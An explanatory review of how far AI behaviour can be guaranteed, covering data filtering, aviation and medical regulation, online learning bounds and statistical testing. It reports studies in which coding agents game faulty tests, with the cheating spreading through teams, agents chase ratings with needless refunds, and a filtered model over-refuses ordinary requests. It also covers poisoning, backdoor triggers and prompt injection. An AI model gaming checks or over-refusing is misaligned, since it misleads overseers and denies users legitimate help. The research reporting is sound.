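The strict version used only the first part and removed every flagged document, which was 8.4 percent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4 percent in the final stage of 50 billion tokens. A milder version used the classifier in the final stage and removed 5 percent of the documents there. The classifier needed less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

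Ignorance was hard to measure because someone who always picks the longest of the four options gets 46 percent of the questions right without knowing any biology. The team therefore dropped the questions that other language models could answer from the options alone, and added a second format in which the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance in the second format, and worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice questions. The team saw no loss on tests of unrelated knowledge, common sense and reading.

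In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered single tokens instead of whole documents, aiming to remove medicine but keep biology. A classifier marked the medical tokens, and during training the models either got no feedback on those tokens or saw a placeholder instead. With placeholders, the largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training an unfiltered model with 1/30 of the computing power.

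The models trained on data filtered by token scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams, but were not noticeably worse in subjects outside biology and medicine. They still produced medical words but rarely used them correctly, and one answer began by describing bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

Filtering also changed how the models responded to later training. Rathi and Radford taught them to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model trained with placeholders learned this better than the unfiltered model, refusing about twice as many medical questions. The model trained without medical documents learned it badly and refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Both filters had the same purpose, and nobody could have inferred this difference from a list of what they removed.

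### How long does the ignorance last?

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further, so O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach their filtered models the subject that had been filtered out. They used up to 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards that developers add after pretraining. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to disrupt its processing of harmful text. It quickly stopped working when they trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, but the same training did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the subject.

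In absolute terms, this is not much protection. The 305 million tokens are about one for every 1,800 in the original training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) that undoing the filtering would take less than $100 of computing time. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be the bigger obstacle, since the collections and test questions from which theirs came cost over $200,000 to produce. Both points seem right, and they suggest that the protection depends mostly on how hard it is to find or write suitable text.

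Maiwald and colleagues ran a similar experiment on models that learn from protein sequences as language models learn from sentences. They left viral proteins out of the training data, and the models became worse at predicting those proteins but hardly changed on others. The effect was larger in larger models, as it had been for Rathi and Radford. Training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance and required at most about 80 dollars of computing time.

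The two teams got different results for how durability changes with model size. As a share of the original training, larger models needed less new text to catch up in Rathi and Radford's experiments, but larger models needed more when Maiwald's team measured how well their models predicted proteins.

A developer can also change the training procedure, in addition to leaving text out. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated ordinary training steps with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. A model with 1 billion weights trained this way needed over 20 times as many medical tokens to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone.

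These figures all come from particular attempts to restore the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that other methods might work better than theirs, so the results don't prove that the models will continue to lack the knowledge for any given number of steps.

### What filtering leaves behind

A model can use information it never learned if somebody supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 further questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant abstract, the filtered models answered well, as the unfiltered model did. This is a problem for any attempt to guarantee outputs by controlling only the training data, because outputs depend on the input as well as the weights. Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of safeguards held up when the models were trained further and then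 asked questions with the abstract included.

A model can also gain an ability from data on related subjects. As Maiwald's models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, those trained on unfiltered data improved on a test about viral proteins. Those trained without viral proteins improved about 36 percent as much (margin of error 13 to 60 percent). They had presumably learned something from other proteins that also applies to viral ones.

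Models can also learn from small fragments of text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in a few of the English web pages it was trained on. A filter that works on whole documents must either remove the entire page or leave the French phrase in. A filter that works on tokens can remove only the phrase, but it makes its own mistakes. Rathi and Radford's best classifier scored 0.89 on a measure that combines missed tokens and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. They could make up for a weak classifier by removing more text, but the model then lost some other knowledge.

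Filtering seems to work less well on tendencies than on facts. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which models trained without toxic and other harmful text were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour. They suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, while a tendency to insult people or comply with harmful requests doesn't depend on any particular document. If so, a developer can keep a model from learning much about a subject by removing documents about it, but can't prevent dishonesty the same way.

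The same team tried replacing the missing knowledge with false information. They had a language model rewrite the scientific documents to include errors, then mixed the results into training. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and the filtered models often scored higher on the dangerous subject after training on the false documents. The team suspects that these documents made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better. This effect surprised the team even though they had commissioned every one of the documents for a known purpose.

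Even a very accurate screen misses some unwanted documents in a large collection. If Olmo 3's developers wanted to exclude a million of its 3.87 billion documents, a screen that caught 99.9 percent of them would miss 1,000. A small number of missed documents can still do harm. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that a small and roughly constant number of malicious documents could compromise models of very different sizes, however much clean text the models also learned from. A larger training set therefore needs a more accurate screen for the same protection.

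The other difficulty is that harmful data may not look harmful. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that training data can pass a screen similar to those Anthropic uses and still make a small research model misaligned. A better screen might catch that data but could still miss effects that depend on the model or on the rest of its training.

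### Learning assurance in aviation

Aviation regulators have a more limited task because the systems they consider do narrower jobs. The network in Pai's example, which spots no-entry signs at airports, doesn't need to learn from the whole web. Its developers can list the conditions in which it will operate, such as the types of sign, distances, weather and light, and then collect pictures that cover them.

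The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed an approach called learning assurance, set out mainly in its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. Engineers can't check a trained network by reading its code, so learning assurance adds checks on the data and the training. Applicants define the operating domain, meaning the conditions in which the system may be used. They also record where the data came from, check the labels, and show that the examples are accurate and represent the whole domain.

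The evidence consists of records of this process and measurements of the finished model. Applicants hold some data out of training and use it to show that the model meets its performance requirements and tolerates small disturbances. They don't have to predict the weights or prove that every output will be right.

Controlling the data here gives engineers a reason to think that the test pictures resemble what the aircraft's camera will record, which a statistical guarantee has to assume. This purpose differs from the one in the argument about guarantees. If a reviewer asks about signs in fog, the applicant can count the foggy pictures, but the developers of a general chatbot can't make a comparable count.

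Networks trained on the same pictures can still behave differently, so an applicant has to document the training data and also measure how the specific network the aircraft will use behaves.

EASA is now turning this approach into regulation. According to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), the agency published its first proposal on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications that respond to the European Union's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the public had three months to comment, and that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. The first proposal covers only systems that assist people or work alongside them.

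## What changes when a system keeps learning after release?

Learning assurance relies on measurements of a finished network, but many systems keep gathering experience after release. Nobody can check this experience beforehand, because users and programs have not produced it yet.

### Weights, memories and conversations

New experience can affect a released system in three ways:

- **Weight updates.** The developers, or an automatic process, train the model further on data from its use. The change usually affects every later answer to every user.
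- **Stored memories.** A program keeps notes on earlier tasks outside the model and adds the relevant ones to later inputs. A note can affect answers until somebody deletes it.
- **In-context learning.** The model picks up a pattern from the text in front of it, such as examples earlier in the same conversation. The effect ends when that text is gone.

Freezing a model rules out only weight updates. Leaving random numbers aside, its output is

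output = f(weights, memories, conversation so far, new question)

A chatbot that has fixed weights but draws on saved memories and long conversations is still a fixed function, though its input is much longer than the user's latest question. A medical chatbot of this kind can therefore give two patients different answers to the same question because of text that its makers never saw. A guarantee proved for every possible input would cover that text, but a failure rate measured on single questions with an empty memory would not, because memories and long conversations change the distribution of inputs.

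*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews several explanations of in-context learning. One is that the model infers which concept the examples share. Another is that its fixed weights carry out something like a short training run while they process the text. Under either explanation, the no-free-lunch argument also applies to examples in a prompt, and biases the model acquired in training determine its next answer.

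Some of the text may come from an attacker. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that a system might read while doing a task.

### Updating the weights

The best-known failure of a system that learned from the public is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016. Users deliberately got it to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. Some of the worst messages only repeated text that users had told Tay to repeat, so not all of them resulted from learning. Microsoft apologised and said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one. Its earlier chatbot XiaoIce had talked with millions of people in China without a comparable scandal, but that was a poor guide to how Twitter users would behave.

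Updates can do damage even when nobody intends harm. Suppose a tiny model multiplies two inputs by two weights and adds the results. It has learned the weights 1 and 1 from an example where the inputs (1, 1) should give 2. After release, it trains only on a new example, where (1, 0) should give 3. Since the second input is zero, training changes only the first weight, which rises to 3. The model now gives 4 for the old inputs instead of 2. The weights 3 and −1 would fit both examples, but the new example alone can't change the second weight. Researchers call this loss of earlier learning catastrophic forgetting, and developers often reduce it by mixing old examples into the new training data.

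Each update also produces a new model, and test results apply only to the version tested. A system that updates every night goes through 365 versions a year. If its developers certify an error rate for each version with 95 percent confidence, up to 18 certificates a year could be false on average. To be 95 percent confident in all of them at once, with the same margin of error, they would need about three times as many test cases per version.

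Another problem is feedback loops, in which a model's outputs influence the data that later become its inputs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes them as a cause of distribution shift. For example, an urgent-care model might wrongly send feverish newborns home. If the clinic records these cases as not urgent and the model learns from those records, each update will reinforce the mistake.

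### A guarantee for any sequence of events

Continued learning can also make a guarantee possible, even when the experience is uncontrolled. The strongest theoretical example comes from online learning, a field that studies learners that make predictions one at a time and find out after each whether it was right.

*Active Learning with Expert Advice* (2013) describes the basic task. In each round, each of N experts makes a prediction, the learner makes its own, and the correct answer then becomes known. The experts can be people, programs or fixed rules, and they don't have to be accurate. The learner's regret is how many more mistakes it makes than the best expert, which nobody can identify until the end.

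A standard method gives every expert a weight of 1 at the start and then repeats two steps:

1. Pick an expert at random, with a probability proportional to its weight, and copy its prediction.
2. Once the answer is known, multiply the weight of every expert that was wrong by e^(−η), where η is a small number fixed in advance.

These weights are scores for the experts and are unrelated to the weights in a neural network. To see why the method works, let M be the learner's expected number of mistakes over T rounds and B the number made by the best expert.

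If experts holding a share p of the total weight are wrong in some round, the learner has a probability p of being wrong too. The update then multiplies the total weight by 1 − p + p × e^(−η), which is never more than e^(−ηp + η²/8). The total starts at N, so after T rounds it is at most N × e^(−ηM + Tη²/8). But it must also be at least as large as the best expert's own weight, which is e^(−ηB). Putting these together and taking logarithms gives

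M ≤ B + (ln N)/η + Tη/8

A large η makes the second term small and the third one large. The best compromise is η = √(8 ln N / T), and the bound becomes

M ≤ B + √(T ln N / 2)

*Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates this result from a 2006 textbook by Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi. With 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.074, so an expert loses about 7 percent of its weight with each mistake. The last two terms of the bound are about 93 each, so the learner should make at most 186 more mistakes than the best expert.

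The proof makes no assumptions about where the questions come from or whether one round resembles the next. *Online-to-PAC Conversions* (2023) proves a more general version of the bound for any sequence of losses and traces it to work by Vovk, by Littlestone and Warmuth, and by Freund and Schapire. The bound holds even against an adversary who knows the method and all the current weights, as long as the adversary can't foresee the learner's next random choice. Those random choices can push the actual number of mistakes above the expected number, but in this example the excess is at most 122 with 95 percent confidence.

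This is a counterexample to the fourth premise of the argument in the first section. Nobody controls the learner's experience or can predict which experts it will favour, but the guarantee only requires the designers to know the learner's update rule. Freezing the learner would remove the guarantee, because an adversary could then make the favoured experts wrong in every later round.

Schurz's meta-induction belongs to the same family of methods. The constant in its bound is larger because the method can be run without knowing the number of rounds in advance. Cesa-Bianchi, Mansour and Stoltz, in *Improved Second-Order Bounds for Prediction with Expert Advice*, also remove the need to know the range of possible gains and losses.

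### What the bound allows

The guarantee is relative, like the one for Solomonoff induction. If the best of the 1,000 experts is wrong 4,000 times in 10,000 rounds, the learner may be wrong 4,186 times, an error rate of almost 42 percent, which would be too high for a medical system.

A hospital could make the comparison more useful by including a model it already trusts as one of the experts. The learner's expected mistakes would then exceed that model's by at most 186, whatever happened after release. But all 186 extra mistakes could be dangerous. Counting a dangerous mistake as 100 ordinary ones doesn't help much, because the bound grows with the largest possible loss, to 18,600 units, which still allows 186 dangerous mistakes.

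The best expert may also change over time, for example when a new drug makes an old handbook obsolete. We can treat every schedule for switching between experts as an expert. With up to four switches there are about 4 × 10²⁹ schedules, but the regret bound rises only from 186 to 584 because it depends on the logarithm of the number of experts. No computer could store that many weights, but *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (2011) gives practical methods whose bounds are only slightly worse than the best achievable.

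Feedback is a harder condition to meet. The learner has to receive feedback on every expert after each round, while a medical chatbot rarely gets any on whether its advice was right. Who receives the feedback also matters. *Learning to Use Learners' Advice* (2017) considers experts that are themselves learning, but only in rounds when the forecaster picks them. An adversary can then choose among three sequences of losses, and for any forecaster, at least one of them keeps its average loss at least 3.8 percentage points above the best expert's, however long the process continues.

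The theorem does not apply to a chatbot that developers keep training on its conversations. This training adjusts billions of interacting weights, and ordinary neural network training has no comparable guarantee for an arbitrary sequence of data.

### Agents that remember their work

Many AI systems now work as agents, in which a language model plans and carries out a task over many steps, using tools. Some agents improve themselves by storing lessons from earlier tasks. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested how these stored lessons affect safety.

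In one experiment, coding agents responded less safely to harmful requests when their context included strategies they had collected from earlier work. In another, researchers gave agents records of past successes and failures, and some agents then put the measure of success ahead of the interests of the people involved. For instance, an agent whose records link refunds to high customer ratings might start giving refunds that nobody needs. Without any records, all the models had an unsafe rate of zero on this test, so running it before release would have revealed no problem.

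The study also found that safety declined gradually when agents improved themselves by training their own weights further, but could drop suddenly after a particular incident when they improved through memory. Occasional checks are therefore more likely to miss a problem that comes from memory.

*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* examines a related risk within a single context, testing whether narrow bad examples in the prompt can cause emergent misalignment without fine-tuning. The harmful content alone is not sufficient, and much depends on whether the prompt presents the new answer as a continuation of the earlier ones. A filter that checks only for harmful text would miss this part of the cause.

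### Cheating in teams of agents

Agents increasingly read one another's work, so one agent's output becomes part of another's experience. Vaid studied the consequences in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), using 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, each of which used a released model with fixed weights.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

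Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. When its agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of submissions, where an automatic check marked each one as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent when the record showed only honest work.

Comparing 94 percent with 7 percent overstates the effect of seeing the cheat. The team instructions included a sentence explaining that the check accepted code that passed the visible tests, and this alone led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat. A later experiment kept the shared record and varied only the number of accepted cheats in it:

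| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The effect is still large, and it is clearest for GPT-4.1, which seldom cheated without an example. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, never cheated. When shown an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials. Its training may explain this, but the result might not hold in other settings, since Vaid cites another team that found an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model did.

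Agents may copy an accepted cheat because they take its acceptance as permission, or because it gives them a method that passes the test. Both reasons seem to matter. Telling agents in one line that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 percent, although the code was the same. Most agents therefore still copied a cheat that was no longer approved. When an AI reviewer took over the marking, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

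Vaid also tested whether the habit lasts. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat received a second problem with an empty record. In the same conversation, 70 percent of them cheated again, compared with 32 percent of agents that had started with an empty record. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' written notes, 39 percent cheated. The habit persisted mainly through the conversation, and the notes transferred little of it, unlike the memories in *Your Agent May Misevolve*.

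In the largest experiment, 256 agents at a time worked in networks where each could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for agents without one. When honest agents posted warnings, the share that cheated reached only 12 percent. The cheating did not become permanent, since none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the next problem.

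All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the figures don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use. But they show that a developer who tests agents one at a time could measure a failure rate of 7 percent and then release them into teams where it is above 90 percent. Controlling the training data would not help, because the agents copied a cheat that appeared after training ended.

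### Change control plans for medical software

Regulators have begun to write rules for systems that change. In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device normally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A program that learned every day would need constant reviews. Congress addressed this in December 2022 by allowing manufacturers to have future changes approved in advance.

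The current advice is in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), whose final version dates from August 2025. A manufacturer submits the plan together with the device, and the plan has three parts:

- a description of the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make;
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how to reduce the risks.

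If a later change follows the authorised plan, the manufacturer doesn't need to apply again. The plan can cover changes that software makes automatically, which the FDA calls "continuous learning", as well as changes that people make. For example, the maker of a program that assesses skin lesions might plan to retrain it on photographs from new cameras and release a new version only if it passes a stated test. The maker wouldn't have to predict what the photographs will show or what the new weights will be. The FDA requires "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness, which is much weaker than a universal guarantee. The FDA's guidance on these plans is not binding, though the legal provision behind it is.

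These plans fit products that change in distinct, foreseeable steps. Generative AI, which produces text or images, is harder to fit. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) notes that a device using it can change through its prompts, the way it looks up documents or its safety filters, as well as through its model. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) adds that existing quality rules require new checks after a design change, but the device's performance may drift without any distinct modification.

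On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on these devices, but it sets no requirements. One idea in it is to assess the devices somewhat as medical boards assess doctors, with an examination, supervised practice and periodic re-evaluation. Another is to accept more uncertainty before release if monitoring afterwards is closer. Lenz thinks change control plans could help with this, but observes that the FDA's device centre has been reluctant to do it in practice. Public comments closed on 19 October, and according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*, American and British regulators are still developing their approaches.

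### The European rule on feedback loops

The European Union's AI Act addresses continued learning in systems that it classes as high-risk, including many used in biometrics or as safety components of products. Under the Act's *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take measures against any feedback loops that remain. In the example with newborns, a clinic might have doctors re-examine a random sample of the babies that the model sent home, and train the model only on those cases.

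The Act also has a counterpart to the FDA's plans. A substantial modification requires a new assessment of the system, but the European Commission's *Article 43* exempts changes through learning if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the first assessment. Providers can't easily determine in advance what a system will learn from unknown users. They can more realistically set limits on how the system may change and tests that every version must pass.

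The EU AI Act leaves some doubt about whether a frozen model with a memory counts as continuing to learn. Its Recital 128 describes continued learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which could include an agent that stores lessons from its work. But most provisions on changes assume that someone can identify the modified system and who is responsible for it. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, warns that this is particularly difficult for general-purpose models and agents, because their intended purpose may be unclear and other companies may modify them.

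None of these duties applies yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as biometrics and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. For these products, the Commission may also limit some requirements, including those of Article 15, where other laws give equal or better protection, as the marked-up Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

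High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply will generally fall under them only after "significant changes in their designs", although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A privately used system released in 2027 could retrain itself every night and stay outside the rules if regulators decide that updating its weights is not a significant change in design.

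## How much can testing the finished system guarantee?

A change control plan relies on testing each new version of the software. Such a test can give a statistical guarantee even if nobody knows what the model learned from.

### Samples drawn after training

Suppose a hospital freezes its medical model, then draws m questions at random from those its patients ask, and has doctors grade the answers. Since the model was already fixed, the grades are like tosses of a biased coin, and Hoeffding's inequality applies without any allowance for how training selected the model. With probability at least 1 − δ,

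error rate in use ≤ error rate on the test + √(ln(1/δ) / 2m)

This formula doesn't include the training data or the number of weights. With 10,000 test questions and δ = 0.05, the margin is 1.2 percentage points for a model of any size. With 10,000 training examples, the margin was 19 points even for a model described in only 1,000 bits.

Zhu and colleagues prove a similar result for models tested on a new kind of problem. Their main bound includes a penalty for the length of the model's description, but the penalty disappears if they choose the model before drawing and scoring a sample of the new problems. With 64 attempts at each of 4,096 problems, the margin is 2.4 points, compared with 6 to 11 points in their main results. They tested each of their four models on the three kinds of problem it had not been trained on. In nine of the twelve cases, the guaranteed accuracy was higher than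 the base model's measured accuracy. The model trained on mathematics did best, with a guarantee 25.9 points above the base model's accuracy on general knowledge.

By testing its model, the hospital can find an upper limit on how often the model fails without knowing what training did to it. The third premise of the argument in the first section is therefore false for failure rates.

Uncontrolled training can still spoil a test if the model learned from the test questions, because a high score may reflect memory. Questions written after training avoid this problem. Developers can also spoil a test by using it too often. If they try 1,000 finished versions on the same 10,000 questions and release the best one, the union bound raises the margin from 1.2 to 2.2 points. If they study the mistakes and retrain the model to correct them, they need a fresh sample, because the new model depends on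 the old questions.

### The rule of three

Testers often want to know what they can conclude from a test without any failures. Let p be the true failure rate. If the trials are independent, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence, we look for the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

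When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

According to what statisticians call the rule of three, a system with a true failure rate above 3/n has less than a 5 percent chance of completing n trials without a failure.

After 3,000 clean trials, the upper limit on the error rate is 0.1 percent. Hoeffding's inequality gives a weaker limit of 2.2 percent, because it has to work for every error rate and is loose near zero. Even within the 0.1 percent limit, a service with a million uses a day could have 1,000 failures a day. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the testers would need three million clean trials. A doctor who spent a minute on each answer would need 25 years of full-time work to check them all. A single failure during a test of n trials raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the testers would need almost 60 percent more trials to support the same claim.

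The limit is much weaker for any small group of questions. If 1 percent of questions are about insulin, 3,000 trials include about 30 of them, and 30 good answers show only that the failure rate on insulin questions is below about 10 percent. The hospital can test insulin questions separately, but only if somebody realises beforehand that this is necessary.

### Conformal prediction

If a model is allowed to give a list of answers instead of a single one, conformal prediction can guarantee how often the list contains the right answer. For example, a model that diagnoses patients could list several possible diagnoses.

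1. Freeze a model that gives a probability to each possible diagnosis.
2. Collect 999 new cases in which doctors have established the diagnosis. Give each case a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis.
3. Sort the scores and find the 900th smallest. Suppose it is 0.93.
4. For each new patient, list every diagnosis whose score would be 0.93 or lower, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 7 percent.

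The list contains the correct diagnosis with a probability of at least 90 percent. To see why, imagine that we also knew the new patient's correct diagnosis and could calculate the score for it. Together with the other 999, that makes 1,000 scores. If the new patient is no different in kind from the others, the new score is equally likely to come first, second or anywhere else in the order. It is no higher than the 900th smallest of the old scores exactly when it is among the lowest 900 of all 1,000, and the chance of that is 900/1,000. (Ties can only raise the chance.)

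The argument requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 1,000 cases is equally probable. I.i.d. cases are exchangeable, and so are cases drawn in random order from a fixed set of records. Exchangeability fails if an epidemic begins after the hospital collects its 999 cases, or if doctors start sending only their most difficult patients to the system.

Even a very inaccurate model reaches 90 percent, but its lists may be too long to help anyone. The guarantee is an average over all patients, so if a tenth of them are children, the lists could be right for every adult and wrong for every child. The true figure also depends on which 999 cases happened to be chosen, although this usually moves it by no more than about two percentage points. The method is harder to use with a chatbot, because nobody can write out all the answers it might give.

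A test also can't reveal how a model responds to something that none of the test cases contain. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) prove this in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* with two models that differ only in how they treat a feature absent from all the test data, such as a secret trigger phrase. One ignores the feature, and the other gives it a large weight. The models have the same accuracy and the same conformal lists on the test, but the second can fail when the feature appears in use. Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that finding such a fault beforehand requires access to the model's internal workings. That is true for a tester who has only those test data, but someone who suspected the phrase could add it to the test.

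### Failure rates too low to measure

Aviation engineers encountered the limits of testing even in ordinary software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system whose probability of failure must not exceed one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the system would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies until the first failure would take about 114 years.

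Butler and Finelli also asked whether engineers could save time by extrapolating from how a program improves as they remove its bugs. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

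Testing is difficult more because of the number of inputs than the hours of use. A flight control system that receives ten inputs a second would receive 360 trillion in 10 billion hours. If a system received only one input a month and engineers could test ten a second, they could cover the same 10 billion hours of use in 16 days. Developers of language models can also speed up testing by running many copies at once, but somebody still has to check the outputs and supply inputs that resemble real use. Littlewood found in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability people can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

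### Estimating rare outputs of language models

A chatbot that refuses a dangerous request once may comply when somebody sends the same request again, because it chooses its words partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open models. When the models always chose the most probable next word, they gave harmful answers to between 0.3 and 16.6 percent of the requests. When the team switched the randomness on and collected 10,000 answers to each request, between 17.9 and 99.5 percent of the requests received at least one harmful answer.

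Collecting 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so the team used importance sampling, a standard method for estimating the probability of rare events. They take samples from a modified version of the model that fails more often, and correct for the modification by giving each answer a weight:

weight = probability of the answer in the original model / probability in the modified model

Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the modified model gives it once in ten. Each appearance in the modified model's output counts as a thousandth of a failure. In 500 samples from the modified model, the answer appears about 50 times, which adds up to 0.05 failures. Dividing by 500 gives the correct rate of one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would probably have found no failures in 500 attempts. Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling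 with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

They also found that the probability of a harmful answer depends heavily on wording. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that a model called Phi-4 would give a harmful answer less than once in a million attempts. For a reworded version with much the same meaning, the estimate was 19 percent. A low failure rate for one wording is weak evidence that the model will be safe when another user asks for the same thing in different words.

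Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, extended importance sampling to much rarer outputs. They tested their method on more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently, some as low as one in a billion. In the cases that were easiest to verify, it was over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than one in 10 million. The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95 percent of the estimates for events this rare typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value. If the estimate is one in 100 million, a service with a billion uses a day might have anywhere from less than one failure a day to about 160.

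An estimate can also be much too low without any warning. If the original and modified models mostly fail in different ways, samples from the modified model may contain none of the original's main failures. The rule of three doesn't have this weakness, because its trials come from the model that people will use.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared several methods for estimating how often small models produce rare outputs, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Some methods searched for an input that would trigger the rare output, found none and returned an estimate of zero, which a careless reader could mistake for proof of safety. Another tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method was less biased, but they suggest that auditors of catastrophic risks may prefer one that overestimates,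 because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm.

Testers can also extrapolate from a small test to a large number of users. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each test request was to produce a harmful output. On a suitable scale, the highest of these probabilities rise in a roughly straight line as the number of requests grows. The team fitted a line to the ten highest and extended it to predict the highest probability in a larger set. Their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time when they extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000.

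Jones and colleagues assume that the test requests and later requests come from the same distribution, and they acknowledge that attackers may change their requests in response to the model. They also fit their line to ten points, and a different test set might give a different line. Developers can use such forecasts to find and fix problems before release, but they are not guarantees.

### Driverless cars

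Cars are a good test of these methods because people already measure how often human drivers crash. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would need 275 million miles without a death to show this with 95 percent confidence. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

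It takes longer to show that the cars are better than human drivers. The table gives the distances that Kalra and Paddock calculated.

| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if the cars have no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

The second row is for cars that really are 20 percent better, with a one-in-five chance that the test will miss the improvement. If their death rate were only 5 percent better, the distance would rise to 215 billion miles.

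Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has now driven far enough to compare its rate of injury crashes with that of human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered over 270 million miles without a driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo reports that they were involved in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a reduction of 82 percent. That is fewer than 200 crashes instead of about 1,000, a difference too large for chance to plausibly explain. The distance is still too short to draw a similar conclusion about deaths, because even with no deaths the cars would need to cover the 275 million miles in the table.

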